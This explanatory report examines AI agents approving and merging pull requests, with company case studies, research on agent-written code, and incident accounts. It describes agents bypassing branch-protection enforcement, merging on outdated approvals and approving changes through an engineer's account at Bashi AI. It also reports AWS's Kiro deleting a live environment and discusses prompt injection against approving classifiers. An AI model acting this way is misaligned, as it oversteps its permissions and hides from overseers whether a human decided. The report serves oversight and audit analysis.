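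One change during the experiment caused an incident. It altered redirects in the site's middleware, the code that handles a request before it reaches a page. The model had labelled the change HIGH, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it. Vercel writes that the classifier caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. This slightly overstates what the classifier did, because it put the change in a risky category but didn't find the fault. The label still led to a human review, as intended, but the review didn't stop the change. The whole scheme relies on that step, and one incident isn't enough to tell how often it fails.

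### When a pull request contains text aimed at the model

Whoever writes a pull request also writes most of what the approving model reads, so they could include text meant to get the model to approve it, which is a form of prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it judges as one stream of text, and nobody has a dependable way to make it follow only the instructions. Vercel cites research by Carlini and others in which attackers got past 12 published defences between 71% and 100% of the time.

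The design therefore limits what a fooled model could do. Gemini gets no tools here, so it can't run code, open files or contact another service. It can return only two labels, which ordinary code turns into either an approval or a warning comment. A coding agent that followed hostile instructions could do far more. If the model fails or returns anything else, the pull request goes to a person. The post calls this "fail-open", though engineers normally use that term for the opposite.

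Vercel also removes invisible characters before the model reads the text, and tests every new version of the classifier against three kinds of manipulation. Pull requests from first-time contributors and other untrusted authors get a label but never an automatic approval. This rule is probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because no wording in the pull request can change it. cubic's *Auto approval*, the documentation for a competing product, describes a similar default for outside contributors to public repositories.

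The main danger of an attack on Vercel's classifier is that the model labels a harmful change LOW. Vercel says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk pull request approved, but this can't be quite right, because a harmless change would have passed without fooling the classifier. The two fixed rules would still apply to a mislabeled change, so the possible damage depends largely on whether the team has assigned code owners to everything that matters. Vercel also watches for reverts and rollbacks, which would reveal a change that broke the site but might not reveal one designed to go unnoticed.

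### Intercom's agents look for the mistake

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, does more than label a change's risk. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a review agent made up of sub-agents that each check one thing. One judges whether the pull request's description explains the problem properly. Another compares the changed lines with the stated intent. Others look for faulty logic, safety problems and breaches of the company's guidance. Engineers refine that guidance by marking the agent's comments as helpful or unhelpful.

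The agent also follows the program's execution beyond the changed lines. In a trial on old pull requests, it objected to a one-line edit to user-facing text. The engineers assumed the objection was a mistake, then found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the codebase. A reviewer would probably have noticed only if they had recently worked on that rule. The company chose this example, but it shows an advantage over a classifier that sees only the pull request. Following the execution might not help the online shop, whose two discount codes could be stored in a database that the agent can't see.

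The agent does not approve large, complex or broad changes and asks the author to divide them. Intercom argues that this makes engineers safer as well as faster, because small changes are easier to test and roll back. But when a change is divided, a fault in how two parts fit together may not be visible in either part alone. Any engineer can still ask for a human review. Merged code reaches customers within 12 minutes on average, and the engineer who ships a change has to watch it in production and be ready to roll it back.

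Intercom's agent evaluates about 60% of pull requests and approves just over 19% of the total without a person, so it approves roughly a third of those it evaluates. A pilot of just over 100 pull requests produced no reverts, which by the Wilson formula is compatible with a true revert rate of up to 3.7%. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes that Claude had written went to production on the agent's approval alone. Intercom doesn't say how many of those were reverted.

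Intercom does report revert rates for its code overall. They were 0.53% for AI-written code and 5.39% for human-written code on the backend, and 0.22% and 2.00% on the frontend. These figures compare code by who wrote it, not who approved it, but Intercom later describes the low rates as those of code that its automated pipeline approved. Agents drive more than 93% of the company's pull requests, and only about 19% of all pull requests get automatic approval. Even if all the automatically approved ones were agent-driven, people approved about 80% of agent-driven pull requests (74 of every 93). Unless these shares were very different when Intercom measured reverts, the low rates are mostly for AI-written code that a person approved.

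Better code may not explain the difference between authors either. If people now write only a small fraction of the changes by hand, those could be the hardest or most urgent ones. It would be more useful to compare similar AI-written changes, some approved by an agent and others by a person.

Intercom also points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. That was inevitable when every change needed a person's approval, and it doesn't count the bad changes that reviewers stopped. Stronger evidence for the company's approach is that downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. But the company was changing much of how it worked during those months, and agents approved only a minority of the changes. It also says that most of its largest outages didn't come from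 changes to product code, so reviewing pull requests wouldn't have prevented them.

### Customer.io asks for more evidence as changes get more complex

Customer.io makes software for sending messages to customers. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes how the company's system assesses each change in three steps. It first measures complexity from the number of lines and files and how many components the change crosses. It then raises the result if the change touches a sensitive area such as permissions or encryption. Finally, it considers tests, rollback plans and other reasons for confidence.

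Assessing tests last prevents good tests from making a big change look small. A restructuring of 500 lines across 15 files is equally complex with or without tests, though good tests make it more likely to be safe. Restructuring several components requires much more evidence than fixing documentation. Changes to architecture or infrastructure always go to a person, however good their tests are.

The system also looks for faults. Bates gives the example of a background job that needed three facts about each user but passed an outside service an existing data object that also contained the user's name and email address. The service stored everything it received. The code compiled and the tests passed, but the agent traced the problem through the code and sent the change to a person.

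Customer.io reports no production incidents from 500 AI-approved changes, and AI now approves more than 60% of its pull requests. As with Meta's runbooks, a short record without incidents proves little, since at the 0.17% incident rate in Meta's data, 500 changes would cause no incidents 43% of the time. The median time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes for AI-approved changes, but the 3.5 hours appears to cover all pull requests before the system existed, including the difficult kind that now go to people and take about a day.

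| Company | AI-approved changes counted | What the company counted | Number | Upper 95% limit (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 671 | reverts | 0 | 0.6% |
| Intercom, pilot only | just over 100 | reverts | 0 | 3.7% |
| Customer.io | 500 | production incidents | 0 | 0.8% |

### Can a company pass an audit without human reviewers?

Companies that handle other firms' data often need an outside auditor to confirm that they control changes to their software. Vercel, which involved its head of governance, risk and compliance from the beginning, argues that the audit frameworks require a company to authorise, document, test and approve changes through a consistent process that an auditor can check. In its view, the approver doesn't have to be a colleague reading the code, although many engineers assume that a person must review every change. The company says it stayed compliant with SOC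 2, a widely used standard for such audits, throughout.

Intercom makes the same argument. It records the agent's comments, its decision, the test results and the merge for every change. Before expanding the system, it asked its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that this evidence would satisfy SOC 2 and several other standards. Its post doesn't quote the auditor's opinion.

At least one official framework allows for this. Augment Code's *Claude Code Review* notes that under guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, organisations decide whether to use code review, automated code analysis or both. Under the same guidance, they should record and triage every problem they find, which is easy to neglect when an agent produces findings faster than anyone reads them.

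Auditors mainly check that a company has suitable controls and follows them, not whether the controls catch bugs. Vercel says its records improved because every pull request now comes with a written rationale, whereas 52% of human approvals had no documentation. A rationale helps an engineer who later investigates a failure, but a model can write a fluent rationale even when its label is wrong.

Under the principle of separation of duties, whoever makes a change shouldn't be able to approve it alone. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a page from the company's training courses, says the principle holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval. Meta, too, keeps code covered by financial-reporting law out of RADAR. A company that wants to follow Vercel would have to ask its auditor which code needs the stricter rule.

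### Approving agents as a product

Other teams no longer have to build such a system. Since September 2026, administrators can let GitHub's Copilot approve pull requests, and its approvals count towards the number that branch protection requires. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is off by default, and administrators can enable it for a whole company or for single repositories and limit it to certain file paths. If someone pushes another commit after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would. Every Copilot review now also includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but this doesn't count towards the required approvals.

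GitHub (2022) introduced a setting to stop its automation service from approving pull requests, because a user could use the service to merge a change that nobody else had reviewed. Under the rules in GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors can't approve their own pull requests, and someone who assigned a task to Copilot can't approve what Copilot produces. The September notice doesn't specify whether Copilot may approve a pull request it wrote.

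In March 2026, Anthropic said in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its review agent wouldn't approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". But in November, the company launched Claude Ship, which can approve them. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes Claude Ship's components.

| Part of Claude Ship | What it does | Can it approve or merge? |
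|---|---|---|
| Code Review | looks for problems, checks its findings and posts them | no |
| PR Steward | repairs failed checks, merge conflicts and problems that reviewers raise | no |
| Claude Approvals | applies an approval policy that the team has written | it can approve changes that the policy allows |
| The `/ship` command | opens a pull request, reviews it and deals with feedback | merging depends on the developer's permissions and the branch rules |

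The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, according to the product's documentation, a pull request can merge without human involvement if the policy permits it and the team has turned on GitHub's auto-merge.

The policy is a plain-language file in the repository. It can use Code Review's findings or the team's own descriptions of risky changes, and it can require a person to approve any changes the team chooses. A sensible team would make a person the code owner of the policy file, as with tests and CI files. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic advises most customers to begin in an observe-only mode, similar to Vercel's first phase. Anthropic also warns that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

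Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts its own changes into three risk levels, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of an October 2026 post by the company. Documentation, internal features and additions behind a flag need no human approval once they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest code needs two. A second classifier can require human review even when the risk level doesn't, and any unresolved finding from the automated reviewers blocks the merge.

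From June to September, that team's merged pull requests more than doubled and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), a modest increase for twice the output. The figures are the company's own, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from the review agents or whether the extra pull requests were easier. Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process.

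Other companies' tools have similar limits. According to a copy of its documentation hosted by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the coding tool Cursor has agents that approve a pull request if it meets the team's criteria and otherwise assign reviewers. The documentation adds that these agents don't replace a full code review. Cubic has a "shadow mode" that never submits a real approval, and teams can list files that Cubic must never approve.

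Teams that want a person to keep approving changes may have to change their settings. Anthropic warns in its course that requiring a certain number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval as one of them. If a team requires one approval and starts letting an agent give it, the rule no longer ensures that a person approves the change. Anthropic recommends requiring approval from code owners, giving every path an owner, and making sure that all the owners are people whose credentials no agent can use.

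## Does agent-written code hold up after it is merged?

Vercel, Intercom and Customer.io report very few problems with AI-approved changes, but outsiders can't check their figures because the code is private. Researchers have followed agents' code after it merges in GitHub's public projects, where anyone can see a change, the discussion of it and every later edit. Many of their studies start from the same collection of pull requests.

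### What AIDev contains

AIDev is a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *VeeReview* (2026) gives its size as 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories, and the later version that Qi and colleagues used has 2.7 million. Many studies use a subset from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. This subset has 33,596 pull requests from five agents in 2,807 projects, all from before August 2025.

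AIDev identifies agents by traces such as Codex's "codex/" branch prefix, Devin's own account and the line Claude Code adds to name itself as co-author. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports an audit of 325 merged pull requests in which the agent had done substantial work in 89% and a person had written the change in 6%. The human changes that researchers use for comparison are harder to verify. Some probably include AI help that left no trace, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are. The dataset also doesn't show whether an agent worked alone or under a developer's close supervision.

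The sample is also early and small. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Some projects have since stopped using pull requests, so these studies don't cover them. Zed, which makes a code editor, turned off pull requests for its tool Delta, to which 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September.

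### Why a merge is weak evidence of quality

Projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex and 43.0% for Copilot. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports merge rates of 84% for documentation changes, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

Ehsani and colleagues examined why a sample of 600 pull requests went unmerged, though 38 were no longer accessible. In 228 cases no person meaningfully engaged with the change, and 142 duplicated other work. Another 99 failed the build or the tests. Reviewers called the code wrong or incomplete in only 34. The sample gave each agent similar weight, so these aren't the proportions for all unmerged pull requests, but a rejection clearly doesn't always mean the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites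 a separate study in which only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

Merged code isn't necessarily good code either. *Who Finishes the Job?* also cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. Codex has the highest merge rate, yet only about 5% of its pull requests have any review record, and the median decision took less than an hour. Developers may have checked Codex's work before opening a pull request. If so, the merge rate leaves out the attempts they discarded.

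Whether an agent's change is merged can depend more on the project than on the change. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance of agents' performance fixes rose from 33% to 84% as the share of other agent pull requests the project had already merged increased. They detected no such difference based on a fix's tests or measurements. Of the 30 merged fixes they re-ran, 12 fell short of the promised speed-up, and 9 of those brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Maintainers may still have picked the better fixes, since only 6 of 23 rejected fixes held up in a smaller test. But the two samples aren't directly comparable, because the rejected fixes all came with a measurement and the merged ones all changed a test.

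### Reverts, rework and security in 37,623 pull requests

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged changes for 90 days. He compared the 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 that people wrote in 810 of the same projects during the same months.

| Who wrote the change | Share merged | Median lines changed | Reverts within 90 days | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
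| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% | |
| Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% | about half as many |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% | no clear difference |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% | no clear difference |
| Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% | no clear difference |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% | more |

Codex wrote about three-quarters of the merged agent changes in this comparison, so any average for "agents" mostly describes Codex. The revert rate for all five agents together is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but for the four other than Codex it is about 13%, slightly above the human rate.

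These revert rates are surprisingly high. Vercel's usual rate, for example, was 1.7%. The rates are probably high because Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if the message of any later commit to the file it changed most mentioned a revert. If an agent corrected a label in the online shop's checkout file, and two months later an engineer reverted a colleague's tax change in the same file, the agent's correction would count as reverted.

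The files that Codex changed had slightly more later commits than those that people changed, so fewer chances for a revert can't explain Codex's low rate. Differences between projects might explain some of it. The study has only 9,750 agent pull requests from the 810 projects with human changes, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes in the revert comparison came from other projects. Those projects may rarely use reverts, for instance because they prefer to fix a faulty change with a new one.

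Kraishan measured later rework by counting later commits to the same file and dividing by the number of lines in the original change. Claude Code had by far the lowest median, at 0.5 later commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people. However, this measure favours large changes. Three later commits give a 50-line change a score of 6 and a 500-line change a score of 0.6. Multiplying each median by that group's typical change size gives roughly 2.5 later commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people, which is hardly a difference. Copilot's files had the fewest later commits.

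Kraishan also searched the added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. He found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Without Codex, the combined rate for the other four agents works out at about 3.5%, still below the human rate. But Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, about twice the human rate. Its changes were far longer, which gives these patterns more chances to appear, although its rate per line was slightly higher too.

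Pattern matching is a crude way to look for weaknesses. An early version of one rule wrongly flagged ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. A match doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the code, and many real flaws match no pattern.

Claude Code nested its code most deeply, typically four levels instead of three, while Codex left fewer overlong lines and "to do" notes than people did. Deep nesting tends to make code harder to follow, but Claude Code may have nested more deeply because its tasks were bigger. Developers chose which agent to use and for what, so these differences are not a fair comparison of the products.

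Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used a measure closer to actual faults. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests from popular Python projects with the same number written by people, and checked how often each group introduced bugs. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Their data run to November 2025.

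### More bug fixes for newer agents' code

The evidence on later agents is less favourable. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. When a later commit changed or removed a line, they classified the commit's purpose, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.

Overall, agents' lines were 11% more likely than people's to change at any given time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% less likely to 45% more likely. The difference was clearer for bug fixes, which had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's within 180 days. After adjusting for the project and the type of file, Xia and Miller estimate that bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than people's, with an interval from 6% to 116%.

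Xia and Miller also ran a security scanner on each commit. Agents introduced 14% more findings per line of source code than people did, and for serious findings the difference was 51%. This seems to contradict Kraishan, but the two studies used different methods. Kraishan counted pull requests with at least one match, and his agents were mostly Codex from before August 2025. Xia and Miller counted findings per line in later code and identified agents by names and signatures in commits, which may pick up a different mix of products.

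*Who Finishes the Job?* also points to more repairs for agent-written code. According to Rahman and colleagues, the study covered 218 projects and checked whether a file changed in a pull request received a verified fix within 30 days. The odds of needing a fix were 62% higher for agents' pull requests. The agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote about 70% of the fixes.

Xia and Miller's most relevant result for automated merges is that ag ­ents' code was changed sooner, relative to human code in the same project, when the project merged more pull requests without review. Each additional ten percentage points merged this way was associated with agents' code being changed about 6% sooner. The interval is wide, from almost nothing to about 12%, and the measure counts every later edit, including harmless ones. Teams that skip review may also be careless in other ways. Xia and Miller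 suggest that weak testing may have a similar effect, but in their data projects with more test changes did worse, though that estimate isn't statistically significant.

### How researchers' choices change the answer

Other studies of later edits reach conflicting conclusions. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged AIDev pull requests in 88 defensible ways.

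Their example of copied code shows how much the choice of which lines to count can matter. About a third of the human lines, but under 4% of the agents', belonged to outside libraries copied into the project or to generated files. Updating a library can replace thousands of its lines at once. Later commits changed 50% of the human lines when copied and generated code was counted, and 30% when it was excluded.

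Another choice is whether to treat each line as separate evidence. A commit that reformats a whole project may change 10,000 lines, but it is one decision by one team. In 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across projects, Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 when the researchers counted each line as independent. That fell to 3, no more than chance would produce, when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

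The combined result for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code was steadier. Their code, most of it from Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method mainly affected how much longer. *Will It Survive?* (2026), which Rahman and colleagues revisit, reported that these four agents' lines were 24% less likely to change at any given time than human lines in the same project. Lasting longer doesn't necessarily mean the code is better, because code can also last when nobody uses it or people are afraid to change it.

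Rahman and colleagues also question Xia and Miller's finding on repairs. When they applied a similar design to their own older data, the result depended on how they classified each commit's purpose. Classification could also matter for newer agents. In Xia and Miller's study, agents made nearly half of the bug-fix edits to agents' lines, and if agents label their commits "fix" more readily than people do, their code will appear to need more fixing. Xia and Miller checked their classifier against one author's labels for 100 commits and found close agreement, which helps, though the sample is small.

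### What managers report

Survey results are much worse. New Relic paid Hanover Research to survey managers online for *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a survey by Undo, and Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* presents one by the polling firm Censuswide.

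| Company behind the survey | What it sells | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic | monitoring software | 200 US managers and executives, 2026 | 78% had more production incidents than a year earlier |
| Undo | debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders in the US and UK, July and August 2026 | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months |
| Qodo | AI code review | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, March 2026 | 89% had at least one AI-related production incident |

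All three companies sell products that customers are more likely to buy if they worry about faulty AI code. This incentive doesn't make the answers false, but it matters how each result is counted.

New Relic describes its 78% figure as incidents from AI-generated code, but the chart behind it covers all production incidents. The same managers reported deploying more often, which could produce more incidents even if each change was as safe as before. 94% of them also rated AI-generated code higher than human code at review. New Relic sees a contradiction between how the code looks and how it runs, but the managers' answers about review and incidents could both be accurate.

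The report's claim that AI code causes "roughly 1.7 times more critical runtime issues" comes from a paper by CodeRabbit, another company that sells code review, and not from the survey. New Relic links to that paper, but Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* attributes the claim to New Relic's study, so readers could easily mistake it for a second, independent finding.

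Undo and Qodo count companies with at least one incident, and a large company will almost inevitably have one. At the rate of 0.17% incidents per change in Meta's data, a company that merged 1,000 agent-written changes in six months would have an 82% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰⁰). That is almost exactly Undo's figure, but Meta's rate comes from 2023, before agents wrote whole changes. Undo's result could therefore come from AI code that is no worse than human code, or from much worse code at companies that merge fewer changes.

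### DORA's findings

The surveys by Google's DORA programme are larger and cover more than AI failures. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of whom used AI at work. It found that teams using more AI delivered software faster, a change from the year before, but less stably. DORA measures instability by how often a deployment needs immediate repair and how much unplanned work follows. Unlike the vendors' surveys, DORA relates failures to the number of deployments.

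DORA still relies on people's own estimates, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as taking more risks. Google sells AI coding tools, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate their drawbacks. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that speed improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) cites DORA's 2026 report on AI's return on investment for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request, a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents, and an increase in the share of failed changes from 5% to 6%. The first two figures can't describe the same teams unless their pull requests fell by more than half (1.6 ÷ 3.42 ≈ 0.47). AI adoption usually increases pull requests, so the two figures probably come from different sources. The much smaller increase from 5%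 to 6% is the return-on-investment model's assumption or estimate for a company adopting AI.

Automatic records from companies that pay for CI show strain earlier, when code is built and tested. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI, which sells a CI service, analysed 28 million runs. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch fell by 7%, and the share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Failed builds are a nuisance, but they also show that the checks caught faults before customers saw them.

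### Why the records and the surveys can disagree

Suppose the online shop merged 200 changes last year, and four of them caused incidents. This year its agents help it merge 600 changes, and nine cause incidents. The manager reports that incidents have more than doubled, while a researcher would report that the risk per change has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, and both are correct. The manager's count matters to customers because they are affected by every incident, but it doesn't show that the agents write worse code.

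The two kinds of evidence also cover different software. Undo surveyed large companies with complex systems that must not fail. In AIDev, about 12% of the agents' pull requests changed only documentation, and a mistake in a public project rarely interrupts payments. The surveys are also from 2026, when companies were giving agents larger tasks than in early 2025.

They also count different failures. Revert counts include some sound changes and omit outages that a company ends by changing a setting. To compare the risk properly, a company would have to publish its incidents per merged change, with separate figures for agents and people doing similar work. Intercom's revert rates come closest, but they don't compare similar changes.

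Undo's question also covers incidents that no study of merged code could detect. Problems linked to the use of AI coding tools could include an agent deleting live data with a single command, without ever opening a pull request.

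## What goes wrong when agents use people's accounts and permissions?

When an agent deletes live data with a single command, it usually does so with an engineer's access rights. Agents can also approve pull requests through an engineer's account, which undermines an assumption behind branch protection. A rule that someone other than the author must approve each change only checks that the two accounts differ, so it works only if a different person uses each account. If one agent writes a change through an engineer's account and another agent approves it through a colleague's, the platform records an approval by the colleague, who may never have seen the change.

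### What a second approval is for

The rule applies separation of duties, a principle much older than software. At the online shop, the clerk who enters a refund shouldn't also authorise it. Otherwise a clerk could send money to a friend, and a typing mistake would go straight to the bank. If a second person has to authorise the refund, fraud takes two people, and a mistake gets through only if both miss it. The same reasoning applies to code that handles money or private data.

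Under SOC 2 criterion CC8.1, auditors check whether a company authorises, tests, approves and implements changes in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't prescribe review by two people, so it doesn't rule out Vercel's and Intercom's argument that an AI system can approve changes. But a company that tells its auditor that a second person approves every change has to be able to show that this happens.

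*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how Bashi AI, a London startup, had trouble showing who had approved changes. Its software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. Prospective clients asked how the company protects those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji, its technical lead, compared the questions he expects the auditor to ask with the records GitHub keeps.

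| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | the account and the time | whether a person or an agent decided |
| Was the approved version the one merged? | the exact revision approved | whether the reviewer looked at all of a change combined from several parts |
| Did the required tests pass first? | when each run started and ended, and its result | which tests the required check contained at the time |
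| Did anything bypass the process? | the current protection settings | past settings, and merges into unprotected branches |
| Who merged it? | the account and the time | whether a person or an agent did it, and on whose instruction |

### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Bashi AI's engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, each with its own task. Some wrote code, one reviewed his colleagues' pull requests, and another coordinated the work and did the merges. The sessions mostly worked through Manji's GitHub account, which had permission to change branch protection. No agent had its own GitHub account.

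The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents because they carried an agent marker or came from his account. For the first two months, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges had none. From 28 September, a rule required every change to the main branch or to production to have a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. There were exceptions in the first week, but the rule stayed on from 3 October.

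From 28 September to 16 October, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests, not counting routine updates by a bot. He searched the saved transcripts of his agent sessions for the approval commands and found that the sessions had submitted all 86. He had set up the reviewing session to examine a colleague's pull request, confirm that the tests had passed on its latest version, and approve it through his account.

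From 3 October, the team merged 263 changes into the main branch, again excluding the bot's. According to GitHub, each had a valid approval from someone other than the author. For 71 of them, or 27%, the only such approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried agent markers. GitHub showed these 57 as an engineer's work approved by the technical lead, but agents had built the changes and submitted the approvals.

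A person may still have decided to accept some or all of the 71 changes. Manji says he sometimes made the decision himself and had a session pass it on, and at other times left it to a session with instructions to look for faults. Both leave the same record, and he didn't note which was which, so anywhere from 0 to 71 of the changes could have been accepted without a human decision. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

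The approvals for the other 192 merges came from the two engineers' accounts, but agents may have done part of the reviewing. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. When asked whether they read and understand every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

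A review of this kind may well be better than a hurried reading by a person alone. The first engineer ran one test five times, and it failed three times, although CI had passed. Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they compared a change with something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. But someone who only checks an agent's findings can easily miss whatever the agent missed.

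A pull request can also merge without meeting the conditions a reviewer attached to its approval. The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that the team first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counts an approval regardless of its text, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. He now advises reviewers to put conditions in a request for changes, which GitHub doesn't count as an approval.

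### Checking the evidence for each merge

Manji also used GitHub's records to check whether each merge had met the rule, instead of assuming that branch protection had enforced it. His check looks at the head, the last commit in the pull request at the time of the merge. A merge passes if both of these statements are true:

- Before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the head. This was that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and nobody dismissed it.
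- The required test ran on the head and passed before the merge. If it ran several times, the latest run to start before the merge is the one that counts.

The exact revision matters because an approval on Monday is no evidence about code that an agent added on Tuesday. The time matters because a test result from after a merge can't have been a reason for merging.

Two merges on 14 October show how this works. Agents had redesigned the interface in a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one, #1337, targeted the main branch, and each of the others targeted the branch of the one below it. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. An agent then merged each pull request into the one below it, starting from the top, and #1337 later brought the combined result into the main branch.

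| | #1337, into the main branch | #1344, into a working branch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the head | 17:51:59 | none, only of an earlier commit |
| Required test on the head | 18:06:05 to 18:06:30, passed | started at 17:27:29 |
| Merge | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Result | passes | fails on both counts |

The engineer had approved pull request #1344 before the agent merged #1345 into #1344's branch at 17:16:47. That gave #1344 a new head commit, which nobody had approved. Nine seconds later, the agent merged #1344. The test on the new commit passed, but it started more than ten minutes after the merge.

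In #1337, the fold also created a new head commit. But this pull request targeted the protected main branch, so GitHub dismissed the earlier approval and blocked the merge until the engineer had approved the new version and the test had passed. The combined version changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. The records don't show how closely the engineer read it before approving it again.

All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October passed Manji's check. Six merges into other branches in that period failed it, all from this stack. They broke no rule, because the team had chosen to protect only the main branch and production, but an auditor reading the history would see the technical lead merging changes on outdated approvals.

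In the week before 3 October, 18 of 59 merges failed the check. In most cases agents had switched enforcement off for a single merge and then restored it, usually under a recorded emergency procedure for a security repair. Someone approved 14 of the 18 afterwards, but never the other four. A merge script also misread GitHub's summary of the test results and recorded four merges as having passed when they hadn't, and nothing else stopped them because enforcement was off at the time.

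A team could run this check regularly, since it took only about a thousand automated queries to cover all 786 pull requests. It is good at finding places where the rule didn't apply or a tool misreported a result, but it can't find the problem with the 71 approvals because all 71 merges pass the check.

This evidence comes from one small company, and the period of full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. He also manages the two engineers he surveyed. He had transcripts only from his own computer, so he couldn't check how the engineers' accounts had submitted their 259 approvals. No auditor has assessed the evidence. These limits cast little doubt on the main finding that GitHub's record of an approval looks the same whether a person or an agent decided. It is unknown how often agents at other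 companies approve changes this way.

### Amazon's disputed incidents

An agent with a person's permissions can do damage without opening a pull request. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported such a case in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, citing four people familiar with it. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let its coding tool Kiro change a live system that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. The agent had its operator's permissions and didn't need a second person's approval. A senior AWS employee called the company's AI-related outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to GeekWire.

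Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon said an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

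The two accounts are compatible on the main point, which is that an engineer had more access than intended and the agent used it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person might have been much less likely to choose that way of fixing a problem. Amazon's reply deals only with permissions, which determine the worst that can happen. How often it happens depends partly on the judgement of whoever holds them.

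The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage linked to AI tools. Amazon called the claim "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

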